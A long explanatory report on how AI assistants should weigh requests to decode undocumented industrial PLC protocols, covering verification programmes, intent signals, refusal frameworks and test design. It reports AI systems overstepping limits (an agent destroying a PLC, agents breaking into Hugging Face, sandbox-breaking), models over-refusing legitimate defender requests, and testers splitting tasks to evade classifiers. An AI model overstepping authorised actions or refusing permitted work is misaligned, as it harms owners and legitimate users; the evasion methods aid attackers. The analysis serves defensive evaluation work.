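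Verifying users does not prevent mistakes by the AI itself. OpenAI acknowledged in August that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment (acting against their users' or developers' intentions) as well as from misuse. At the time, it was investigating how its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though it said GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved. OpenAI advises Daybreak users to isolate their agents from production systems and the open internet. That advice is essential at a plant, since Claude destroyed a PLC belonging to Forescout's researchers even though they were experienced.

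### Privacy

Verification requires applicants to submit identity documents, and both programmes limit arrangements under which the AI company keeps none of a customer's data. The limits are reasonable because the companies can't detect misuse in conversations they never see. But a utility's conversations may include recordings from its control network, which could stay useful to an attacker for years.

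Prompts sent to AI providers can leak. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes a test for the industrial security firm Dragos in which testers planted hidden markers in two million AI prompts. The markers revealed three breaches at AI providers, theft of prompts, and cases where zero-retention settings had no effect. Dragos sells security products and benefits from such findings, but the method is sound, because a marker that turns up where it should not be is hard to explain without a leak.

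Anthropic is preparing an option that will let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. Until then, a utility can reduce the damage from a leak by removing site names and network addresses from a recording before uploading it. The assistant rarely needs these details to work out what a message means.

### Models without an identity check

OpenAI predicted in February that many capable models would soon be available, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. People can run these models on their own computers without proving their identity or leaving records for a company to inspect. OpenAI therefore wanted to move quickly, so that defenders would get strong models first. A critic could doubt that identity checks will stop attackers, who can avoid them by using other models.

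How far the critic is right depends on the task. The strongest models may still outperform free ones at extracting a secret cipher like TETRA's or finding an unknown flaw in a safety controller. If so, a few months' delay would give manufacturers time to prepare repairs. But an open-weight model already managed to divide a simple protocol's messages into fields in the SEMPRE tests, so an identity check for that work would stop few attackers. Under the present rules, the integrator who needs to do that work could not apply.

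## Signals that separate repair and research from attack

When an assistant can't check who a user is, it has to judge from the request, the files that come with it and any explanation the user offers. The earlier cases show that these may reveal little. Dragon Sector read a train's control software, Midnight Blue extracted a secret cipher, and the Triton attackers worked out Schneider's protocol. At that stage, all three were doing much the same thing without the manufacturer's permission.

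The honest teams and the attackers differed mostly in what they did later. No honest team is known to have sent commands to a working plant without its operators' consent. The honest teams gave their results to somebody who could act on them, such as a competition authority or the Dutch NCSC. The attackers targeted other people's plants and hid from the staff. Triton's developers designed it to keep the refinery looking normal, and the S7 hackers disguised their scripts as monitoring tools. Honest researchers also keep secrets, as Midnight Blue did before it published, but its work did not require deceiving a control room.

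A request for help deceiving a plant's own staff is a strong warning sign. Most attackers will not ask for this at the start, so an assistant also has to use weaker signals.

### What each signal proves

Someone who uploads a photograph of a PLC and a recording of its messages probably has access to one. This access proves little about their purpose, because anyone can buy the equipment. Nozomi's researchers found their equipment on sites such as eBay, and the Triton attackers had probably tested their work on a real controller. Requiring users to have a PLC would also exclude honest people, including the maintainer who rewrote the S7 library for Python without owning one.

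The owner's permission separates the cases better. A railway had hired SPS, whereas the intruders at Petro Rabigh had no permission. But a user can easily invent or forge a contract. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, lets Claude give such claims some weight in borderline requests, as when a penetration tester asks about existing malware, but warns that people also make them to trick the model. Requiring permission would also exclude valuable research like Midnight Blue's, which was done without permission from the networks its findings affected.

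Models can give a user's stated purpose too much weight. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) used two different introductions to ask three leading models to collect files from a company's cloud storage that were likely to contain passwords, then erase the activity logs. All three models refused the request with one introduction and complied with the other. The paper concludes that decisions should rest on the technical content of a request. That is right about good purposes, which anyone can claim, but a user who admits to a bad purpose is more believable because hardly anyone has a reason to make that up.

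Knowing whether a device is on a test bench or running a process helps an assistant judge how much damage an accident could do, but a user's answer is almost no evidence of intent. Honest users have good reason to answer truthfully, because the right advice depends on it. A dishonest user can also say the device is on a bench, and that may be true, since attackers prepare on benches too.

The difference between reading values and sending commands is harder to fake, because an assistant can see what its own program does. This signal is limited, though, because reading can do harm even if no command follows. The agencies think the S7 hackers were reading data to prepare later changes, and NSA also lists the loss of process recipes and control strategies among the possible consequences.

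If a user asks for a defensive product, such as a rule that raises an alarm when certain messages appear, the assistant can supply only that. An attacker who asked for the rule as a pretext would get something poorly suited to carrying out an attack. But a detection rule has to describe what it detects, as the 2018 TriStation tools did, and before an attack is public, that description may tell an attacker something new. This signal also doesn't help identify people doing repairs, because they want a working machine, not a defensive product.

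The type of equipment indicates how serious the harm could be. A safety controller deserves more care than a label printer, and a recording of a device's traffic or a copy of its software often reveals what the device is, even if the user says otherwise. But the model number may not reveal where the device is used. S7 controllers run food factories and waterworks, and the NSA notes that defence manufacturers also use them.

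A user's history can help, but relying on it is unfair to people with a one-off problem. SPS had no reason to ask about locked trains until a train would not start. A patient attacker could also build up a harmless record, and the Triton group was patient enough to stay inside one refinery's networks for months. Or an attacker could take over somebody else's account.

No single signal would have sorted the cases. They work better together because a false story has to be consistent across all of them. Someone who claims to own a packaging line but uploads messages from a pumping station gives an assistant good reason to stop and ask. Many attackers are careless enough to make that kind of mistake, though a careful liar would avoid it.

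### Irregular's framework

Irregular's *Navigating Dual-Use*, which the AI security company published in 2024, offers a way to turn such signals into a decision. It starts from the premise that any policy will refuse some honest people and help some dishonest ones, so an AI company should weigh the two errors against each other openly. Irregular recommends considering four things:

- harmfulness, or how strongly the request itself points towards harm
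- technical complexity, because basic techniques are usually easy to find elsewhere and expert ones are not
- user context, including how long someone has used the system and how their requests have developed
- timing, because an attack on a newly published flaw can hit many systems that nobody has repaired yet

The company can then allow the request, allow it and monitor what follows, allow it after some verification, refuse it and monitor, or simply refuse. Verification can range from a phone number to a full identity check. Monitoring lets a reviewer revisit both permissions and refusals once the user's behaviour is clearer.

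The range of responses suits industrial work well, but two of the four considerations need adjusting. Irregular treats simple knowledge as widely available, but an undocumented protocol can be simple and still unavailable because nobody has published it. Irregular also expects most people who need expert knowledge to work for known organisations that can pass an identity check, but repairers often don't. On timing, it suggests that a company might refuse to write attacks on new flaws but allow older ones, since most systems should have been patched by then. Many PLCs will never be patched, so for these devices it would be better to ask whether owners can fix the flaw and whether attackers are currently using it.

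Linder and colleagues, most of them at Irregular, later developed the approach into five ratings. One is how much of an attack the answer would complete. Help with looking for flaws in private code completes a small part, help with writing an exploit for a flaw completes the main technical work, and help with finding targets and running the attack completes nearly all of it. The other ratings are the possible harm, the expertise involved, the benefit to defenders, and how often legitimate users make such requests.

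These ratings do not account well for repair. The strictest sample policy in the paper allows only requests with low risk and at least a moderate benefit to defenders. An assistant following it literally would refuse to convert photographs from one file format to another, which the paper rates as having negligible defensive benefit. It could refuse a request about a gateway for a labelling machine for the same reason. Almost any request about an obscure PLC is also rare, although Linder and colleagues call rarity only a weak sign of bad intent. They describe the ratings as structured expert judgment and do not measure how often a policy based on them would decide correctly.

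Anthropic takes a broader view of benefits in its constitution. It counts economic value, which would include getting a packaging line running again, and tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe. This view is a better starting point for judging repair requests than defensive benefit alone, though it is in tension with the company's classifiers, which deliberately block requests that are probably harmless.

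An assistant can also give part of an answer. OpenAI's *Model Spec* mentions "safe completion" alongside refusal, meaning an answer that helps but leaves out the dangerous part. The user has to know that something is missing, because an integrator who mistook a partial list of a machine's stop conditions for a complete one could build a dangerous gateway from it. Anthropic allows Claude to withhold information but not to deceive, and it counts deliberate vagueness to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty.

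### A packaging line with no supplier

The packaging line's integrator uploads messages recorded between the old PLC and its control panel. The integrator asks what they mean, and later how the labeller can read the carton count and stop the belt. Nothing in the request suggests harm, the files match the integrator's account, and a professional could do the work without AI in days or weeks. Nobody is known to be attacking this PLC. These signals are enough to justify explaining the messages and helping the labeller read the count. They also justify helping with the stop command, as long as the conversation is monitored for a change of direction. Requiring verification would exclude the integrator, who can't join the existing verification programmes, while an attacker could use another tool.

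Before decoding anything, the assistant could suggest ways to avoid the work. Another company may have bought the vanished maker's designs and kept the manuals, or somebody may already sell a suitable gateway. An off-the-shelf product still needs checking for security flaws. In April 2026, Forescout announced new flaws in widely used Lantronix and Silex converters, which connect old serial equipment to modern networks, and noted that attackers had already targeted such converters in the energy sector. A qualified engineer might also be able to wire the labeller into the line's stop circuit, so that stopping the belt never depends on a decoded message.

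If none of this works, the assistant could label the parts of each message, mark which labels are guesses, and explain how to check them against the control panel. It should ask whether the owner has a spare PLC, who works near the belt, and how anyone will reach the gateway from outside the plant. It should decline to test commands on the running line, however good the integrator's reasons are.

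### A controller bought second-hand

An independent researcher has bought a used PLC and wants to know whether its protocol checks who is sending a command. This request carries more risk than the integrator's, because the answer applies to every plant that uses the same model, and owners may need years to replace it. The researcher also has no client or employer to mention. But the device is on a bench, where testing it doesn't put anyone else's process at risk, and security researchers often ask this question.

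It seems right to allow, with monitoring, requests to explain the messages and to test whether this one PLC accepts commands from an unknown sender. A finished attack program is better suited to verified access, which an individual could not get today. Withholding the program protects very little if the protocol has no authentication, but it protects more if the PLC has working access controls and the researcher has found a way around them. In that case, a clear report of the weakness may be all the manufacturer needs.

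The assistant could help write that report and a detection rule. It could point the researcher to the manufacturer's security contact, or to CISA or a national response team if the manufacturer has closed or does not reply. It could also ask what the researcher plans to do with the findings, because an honest newcomer may never have heard of coordinated disclosure, though the question will not expose a fraud. The assistant should decline to help find plants that use the PLC or build a program to control it remotely in secret, since neither is necessary to show that the flaw exists.

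### A controller found on the internet

A third user says they found a controller at what looks like a waterworks through a search service for internet-connected devices, and asks how to see what the controller is doing. The user has revealed the most important fact, that the controller belongs to someone else. The NSA says the S7 hackers found targets through the same kind of service.

The search may be innocent. Forescout used one like it to count exposed devices for its OT:ICEFALL study, and some people who find a waterworks this way will be worried about it. But nobody needs to connect to the controller and read its values to count devices or warn an owner. The assistant should refuse to help the user do so, even if the user promises to change nothing, and monitoring is reasonable in case the user rewords the request.

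The assistant can still explain why the exposure is dangerous and how to report it. For American plants, it could suggest CISA's operations centre, which NSA and its partners list as a contact for suspicious activity involving these PLCs. It could also suggest telling the owner, if the user can identify them without interacting with the device.

Suppose the user now says that the waterworks is their employer. The assistant can help without believing this. It can advise taking the controller off the internet, changing default passwords and calling the integrator who installed it. Only somebody in charge of the plant can follow this advice, so a liar gains nothing from it. An assistant that doubts a user's story can often give help that is useful only if the story is true.

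### Harmful work in innocent pieces

An attacker could avoid all these judgments by dividing a harmful task into small requests that each look harmless, perhaps in separate conversations. Irregular acknowledged this in 2024, and Linder and colleagues call their method necessary but not sufficient because it rates one request at a time. Their example is GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025.

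An attacker targeting an unauthenticated protocol hardly needs to split the work across several requests, since one explanation of the messages is nearly enough. Splitting matters more for complicated attacks, in which the attacker uses one request to find a flaw, another to get past a password and a third to hide the result.

Legitimate users also make their requests in stages. An integrator building a gateway starts with a recording of the traffic, then asks for the meaning of one field, a program to read the data, and finally a stop command. An assistant that treated this sequence as suspicious would turn away most people who build gateways. The assistant can learn more from whether the requests together fit the job the user described. A gateway project does not need a list of exposed controllers or a way to avoid the plant's alarms.

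Companies can look for attacks divided across conversations by keeping a record that spans them. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) tested this on hacking-contest exercises, mixing in ten ordinary, harmless conversations for each harmful one. The monitor that kept a record caught between 81.1% and 87.2% of the divided attacks, compared with 75.0% for a standard monitor, and stopped those it caught after fewer harmful steps. Depending on the setting, it wrongly refused something in 2.35% to 3.09% of harmless conversations, compared with 2.72% for the standard monitor.

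This is a real but modest improvement. The test counted a campaign as caught if the monitor denied any one of its harmful requests, so an attacker may have obtained other pieces first. False positives would also matter more in ordinary use, where harmful conversations are presumably much rarer than one in eleven. At the tested rates, the monitor would mistakenly refuse a request in 23,500 to 30,900 of every million harmless conversations. None of the exercises is described as industrial, and if an attacker sends some pieces to another company's model, neither company has the full record. The paper concludes that this monitoring helps but does not solve the problem.

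### When an authorised agent does the damage

A request can pass all of these tests and still lead to an accident that breaks a machine. Forescout's researchers owned the PLC that Claude destroyed, knew what they were doing and meant no harm. According to Anthropic's *Alignment* page, the company has also seen Claude take unintended actions in its own evaluations and internal use.

The most relevant official advice is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which nine agencies from seven countries issued on 3 December 2025. This voluntary guidance is for owners of critical infrastructure who want to use AI in their plants. It does not discuss reverse engineering, but much of it applies to an agent helping with an undocumented protocol.

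The agencies write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, partly because the models can invent plausible but false information. The agencies advise owners to limit active control by AI unless a person is involved, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. An assistant could apply this by explaining what a command appears to do and leaving an engineer to decide whether to send it. If the blockage on a train might be a safety function, the assistant can show which conditions trigger it, but it should not declare the train safe.

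Testing should begin on dedicated equipment, move to realistic devices outside production, and only then reach the working plant. The owner of the packaging line may not have a second PLC, but buying one second-hand could cost less than losing the only one. If none is for sale, that is a reason to go no further than reading values. The agencies also want owners to be able to return to ordinary automation or manual control if the AI fails. For an integrator, this means having a tested copy of the old program before changing anything.

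CISA and its partners prefer that the plant send data out without giving the AI system permanent access. That suits protocol work, since an assistant can explain a recording without being connected to the machine that produced it. The recording also needs protection. The agencies warn that network diagrams, logic diagrams and descriptions of operating sequences stay useful to attackers for a long time, and an assistant can easily produce all of these while decoding a protocol. It could suggest at the start that the integrator store its notes as carefully as a password.

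Requiring a person in the loop helps but is not sufficient. Experts worked with Claude throughout Forescout's project and still lost the PLC. The loss was small because the device was not running anything. The agencies suggest checking AI output against independent evidence, such as another sensor or an operator's own senses. On the packaging line, that could mean someone watching the belt with a hand near the emergency stop.

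Forescout argues that defenders who must approve every action may be too slow if attackers automate attacks on many targets at once. It wants organisations to decide in advance which defensive actions to delegate, within what limits, and how to reverse them. This argument is reasonable for blocking an intruder's connection at night but has little force for repair work, where a few hours of testing cost money without helping an attacker.

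Explaining how to do something differs from doing it, even when the user has full permission. Linder and colleagues suggest that a company might let a model provide guidance or code but not carry out the same task itself. Anthropic likewise considers harm that Claude causes directly generally worse than harm that someone else causes with its help, and compares the two to a locksmith who breaks into a house and one who teaches a lockpicking class. The difference also matters for a practical reason with industrial equipment, because an engineer at the machine can see a jammed carton or a colleague's arm, while an agent that has only the PLC's messages may not know that either is there.

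The law firm Pillsbury notes that the guidance does not explain how to divide liability, and that fault may be hard to establish if nobody can reconstruct how an AI system reached its output. The agencies do recommend logging an AI system's actions under an identity separate from those of people and other machines. An integrator who lets an agent access a customer's PLC would be wise to keep such a log, since it may be the only way to show afterwards whether the engineer or the agent sent a command.

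## How to test whether an assistant draws the line well

Nobody appears to have measured how assistants treat requests like those from the integrator, the independent researcher or the stranger who found a waterworks online. An AI company could write sensible rules for such requests and still run an assistant that refused to help most repairers. To find out whether its assistant does this, the company would need a different kind of test from those that measure how well models can carry out attacks.

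### Why capability tests don't answer the question

Booz Allen's laboratory test and AISI's Zero Energy network measure what models can do, as does *PLCBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents with access to a PLC can cause lasting physical effects. The hacking contests in OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) also measure capability, and scores there rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November with a newer model. These results help a company decide how careful to be, but they don't show whether it is careful with the right people, because a company that refused every industrial question could publish the same score as one that answered them all.

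To judge where an assistant draws the line, a company needs to know how often the assistant refuses legitimate requests, how often it helps with harmful ones, and how much its help adds to public sources and other tools. Each figure is misleading alone. An assistant can get a perfect score on one of the first two by refusing everyone, including repairers, or by helping everyone, including attackers, and a harmful answer matters little if it adds nothing to what is already available. Scale Labs, the research arm of the AI company Scale AI, complains that most safety benchmarks measure only whether a model helps when it shouldn't.

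### Defenders whom models refused

The most detailed study of models wrongly refusing defenders comes from Scale AI. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, yet the models refused 12.2% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, 6.6%.

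The models most often refused some of the most urgent work, including 43.8% of requests about hardening a system (closing its weak points) and 34.3% of those about analysing malware. They refused no requests about reading logs. They also refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest.

The models refused 21.8% of requests from students who said they were authorised and 11.6% of other requests. Part of this gap could arise because people mention permission when they ask for something risky, so Campbell and colleagues removed the statements of permission and tried the same tasks again. Refusals fell to 13.7%, so most of the gap evidently came from the wording. The refusal rate reached 50% for requests that contained both an attack word and a claim of permission, but that figure is weak because the paper's percentages imply that there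 were only about ten such requests.

Nearly nine in ten refusals appear to have gone to requests with none of the listed words, so a company could not fix the problem by deleting a few words from a blocklist. A model trained to predict the refusals did much better when it used the meaning of the whole request than when it used only attack words and claims of permission. An integrator is therefore at risk of refusal, because a question about stopping a belt resembles a saboteur's however politely the integrator phrases it.

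The three models date from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. The study also used text patterns to detect refusals, and it counted advice to consult a professional as a refusal. That is usually fair in a student competition, but "have a qualified engineer test this before the belt moves" may be the best part of an answer about a packaging line.

Earlier tests relied on artificial requests. CyberSecEval 2, for example, measured false refusals on invented hacking challenges. The competition supplied real requests whose purpose the researchers knew, which are rarer.

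### Figures from Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies publish some of their own results in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers a test of Claude as a coding agent, with 61 malicious requests and 61 that Claude should help with. Anthropic ran each request ten times, without the classifiers it adds to Fable.

| Model | Malicious requests refused | Permitted requests helped |
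|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% |
| Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% |
| Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% |

Opus 5 helped with the most permitted requests and refused the fewest malicious ones, an expected trade-off. But the sample is so small that each request accounts for 1.6 percentage points, and the highest and lowest figures in the right-hand column differ by less than two requests.

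The permitted requests in this test include testing websites for vulnerabilities, but Anthropic's July list put penetration testing in the category that Fable's classifiers should block. The same request could therefore count as a success whether Claude helps with it or the classifier blocks it.

A false-positive figure may not count every block that stops a researcher, because Anthropic defines false positives as blocks that the classifier "is not intended" to make. Fable 5.1 may look for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, since Anthropic considers searching compiled programs more common among attackers. A researcher with a second-hand PLC usually has only the compiled program, so a block in that case follows the policy and does not count as an error.

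Anthropic measured wrongful blocks on real traffic. It sampled cyber-related sessions with older Claude models, used a language model to pick out the purely defensive ones, and checked how many the new classifiers would block. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5. Using real traffic is a strength of this method, but repairing equipment isn't defensive security work, so the sample may leave out the people whom Anthropic's rules serve worst.

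ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports that Anthropic found 60% fewer cybersecurity false positives with that model. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 made about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with safeguards that Anthropic calls equally robust. Some blocks are correct, so a 60% fall in blocks may not be a 60% fall in false positives, and neither report gives the rate for industrial work. The only overall rate comes from Anthropic, which said that Fable 5 passed fewer than 5% of sessions to an older model. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5* (2026) points out that this includes justified blocks, so it is an upper limit on the disruption to honest users.

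Results on blocking misuse look better, at least for plain requests. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that Fable 5's safeguards blocked every offensive task when nobody tried to evade them. An automated attacker that could back up and try again succeeded in 5.4% of attempts, compared with 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic cautioned that most of these tasks were simple and unlike real attacks.

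Testers with more time found a way around Fable 5.1 that scoring each request separately would miss. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing firm, spent about 74 hours on it. In ten sessions, the testers split a task into pieces that Anthropic's policy allows. Four of those sessions produced a working attack, with a weaker model supplying the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable, which would mean Fable's help added little, but nobody ran that comparison.

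Another outside tester, Gray Swan, had an automated attacker seek information on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. The attacker got useful answers to two, both dual-use. This is excellent resistance to attack, but whether it is good for honest users depends on how many of the other 98 dual-use questions an engineer might need to ask.

The safeguards section of OpenAI's post describes training, monitoring and outside testing but gives no rate of wrongful refusals. It says that no system can guarantee it will prevent all cyber misuse without severely affecting defensive work. OpenAI's later figures for Daybreak show how strict its models are, but not how many of the people they refused had a good reason to ask.

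### How much the help adds

Uplift is the hardest quantity to measure, and companies have tried harder to measure it in biology than in industrial security. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to work on a scientific problem with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have finished in time without the model.

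These are estimates of how people would have managed without the tool. People who have just used it for two days are poor judges of that, and graders have to guess too. The exercise also shows why finishing a task is a weak measure, since no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it mattered. Forescout's WAGO experiment also lacked a comparison without AI.

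### Test sets with industrial requests

*CySecBench* (2025), a set of prompts for testing models, has a category for attacks on control systems, including PLCs. Because it contains harmful requests without legitimate counterparts, a model could get a perfect score on it by refusing any question that mentions a PLC.

*Code as a Weapon* (2026) deals with a different fault in such collections, which is that they mix requests for working programs with requests for explanations. A panel of five language models sorted the requests into these two kinds by majority vote. The distinction is useful for most software, where a description of an attack still leaves a lot of programming to do, but less useful for an unauthenticated protocol.

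One set of requests in the paper disguises malicious aims as professional work, such as a penetration test or a compliance audit. Another set consists of innocent-looking requests from software developers. Both are closer to what a careful attacker would send an assistant. A test for protocol work would need honest requests that look just like them.

### An invented example with 10,000 requests

Suppose an assistant receives 10,000 requests about industrial protocols, and 20 come from people who mean harm. A filter catches 95% of those 20 and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic would be similar for any rare kind of misuse.

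The filter stops 19 attackers and misses one. It also blocks 5% of 9,980 legitimate users, which is 499 people. The share of blocked users who are malicious is therefore:

19 / (19 + 499) = 3.7%

Honest users outnumber attackers so heavily that if a filter classifies 95% of each group correctly, 96% of the people it blocks are honest.

That may still be worthwhile. Suppose each wrongful block costs the user $500, about half a day of an engineer's time. The 499 blocks cost $249,500, or roughly $13,100 for each attacker stopped. If an attacker could at worst halt a packaging line at a cost of $5,000, the filter would cost more than it saved. Idaho National Laboratory put the revenue lost in the second Petro Rabigh shutdown at about $938,000. For equipment like that, the filter would pay for itself if one in 71 of the attackers it stopped would otherwise have caused such a loss. If people could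 die, the case for the filter would be stronger, and dollars would no longer be a good measure.

The chance that blocking a request prevents the harm depends on how much the answer would add to what an attacker could already do. That chance is close to zero for a basic question about S7 and would have been higher for TriStation in 2016.

Making the filter stricter quickly becomes expensive. Suppose a tighter setting catches 99% of malicious requests but wrongly blocks 20% of legitimate ones. On average, it stops 0.8 more attackers and blocks 1,497 more honest users, which costs about $936,000 per additional attacker. That nearly equals the refinery's loss, so even if every additional attacker would have shut down a refinery, the tighter setting would barely break even. It could make sense for safety controllers, where an attack might release toxic gas, but it is hard to justify for label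 printers.

An average can also hide which users are wrongly blocked most often. If 500 of the legitimate requests came from integrators, the filter could wrongly block 300 of those and only 2.1% of the rest and still have the same 5% error rate. A company that looked only at the total would not notice that it was blocking most of the integrators' legitimate requests.

The same filter might be adequate if a flag sent the conversation to a reviewer instead of ending it. Reviewing 518 conversations to find 19 attackers is manageable, and the other 499 people would still get their answer, though they would lose some privacy.

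### A test for protocol requests

A good test could start with pairs of requests that differ in only one signal. The answer should change if one request has an integrator uploading a recording from a customer's machine and the other says the machine belongs to a stranger. It should stay the same if one request says "exploit" where the other says "weakness". A third pair could add an unsupported claim of permission to one request. Campbell and colleagues found that such claims made the older models stricter, while Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims it couldn't verify, so a test should check for both too much suspicion and too much trust.

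A simple score is the share of legitimate requests that the assistant helps with, minus the share of harmful ones:

score = P(help | legitimate) − P(help | harmful)

An assistant that helps everyone or refuses everyone scores zero. The invented filter would score 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. The formula treats both errors as equally bad, so the testers should also publish the two rates separately, by type of equipment and by trade. Some pairs should be whole conversations, since an attacker can split a task across messages and an integrator works in stages.

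The test set must be large enough to support the claims based on it. If an assistant helps with none of 100 harmful requests, it could still help with about 3% of such requests overall. To show with reasonable confidence that the rate is below 1%, testers need about 300 different harmful requests with no failures. Repeating one request ten times tests whether the assistant is consistent, but it still counts as one request toward that total.

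People who do the work should grade the answers. A repairer can tell whether the explanation would get a machine running, an integrator can tell whether a gateway built from it would work, and a plant safety engineer can tell whether following it could hurt someone. They should grade the answers without knowing which assistant wrote them. If a block sends the request to a weaker model, they should grade that model's answer. They should also count a sensible precaution as help. Language models could grade most of the answers cheaply, provided that the experts check a sample, because a model may mark a plausible but wrong stop command as correct. Anthropic sought similar advice from internal and external experts before it retrained its biology classifier.

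Measuring uplift requires human participants as well as test requests. The testers could invent a protocol, load it onto bench equipment and randomly assign participants to three groups. One group would have only public sources, another would also have a free open-weight model, and a third would also have the assistant under test. The testers would then compare how long each group took and how many message fields it got right. An invented protocol would put no plant at risk if the answers leaked. It also can't be in any model's training data, which avoids a problem in the SEMPRE study, where o3 had apparently memorised S7.

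Comparing the assistant with public sources alone would show how much AI adds in total. Comparing it with the open-weight model would show what this company's refusals could prevent, which is more useful for setting its rules. The study should test beginners and experienced integrators separately, because the assistant may turn a beginner into a competent amateur but slow an expert down.

### Where such a test would fall short

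Invented requests are tidier than real ones. A repairer in a hurry may upload a blurred photograph and write two words, and testers may give their imaginary attackers less convincing stories than real attackers would tell. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently. Anthropic's method of sampling real traffic avoids these problems, but the grader has to guess the user's purpose from the same text that the classifier saw. Training exercises for plant engineers could supply real requests with known purposes, as the student competition did, though the participants wouldn't be under the pressure of a real breakdown or an angry customer.

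Experts are scarce too, and the comparison groups would need many people. Suppose 30% of participants worked out the protocol with public sources and 40% did so with the assistant. To have a good chance of detecting that difference, the testers would need about 350 people in each group. They may not find that many integrators willing to give up two days. Measuring time and accuracy instead of simple success would reduce the number needed, and beginners are easier to recruit. But a small study could easily miss a difference that matters, so a finding of "no significant uplift" from 20 people would be very weak evidence that the assistant doesn't help.

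Publishing the paired requests could help attackers by showing them which sentence changes the assistant's answer, and publishing the harmful answers that got through would help them more. Companies might also train their models to pass a published test. The testers should therefore publish the design, the number of requests, the error rates and how often the graders disagreed, but give the requests and failures only to the company whose assistant they tested. If a failure exposed a real flaw in a PLC, they should tell its maker through coordinated disclosure. Outsiders can't check the result if the requests are secret. A government institute such as AISI could hold the requests, run them on several companies' assistants and replace some of the requests each time.

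Testing with invented requests can't show how many real ones are malicious. If 200 of the 10,000 users were attackers instead of 20, 28% of the people the hypothetical filter blocked would be malicious, and if only two were, the share would be 0.4%. Only the AI companies can see the real requests, and they can't count the attackers who fooled them. The two error rates can still be useful without this number, as long as nobody presents them as the share of blocked users who were malicious.

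Results also go out of date quickly. Within five months, Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 and changed what the classifiers blocked. A company could run the paired requests before every release, but it could not recruit hundreds of participants that often. The human comparison might have to wait for a large jump in ability, or for a new open-weight model good enough to change what an attacker can do without the company's help.
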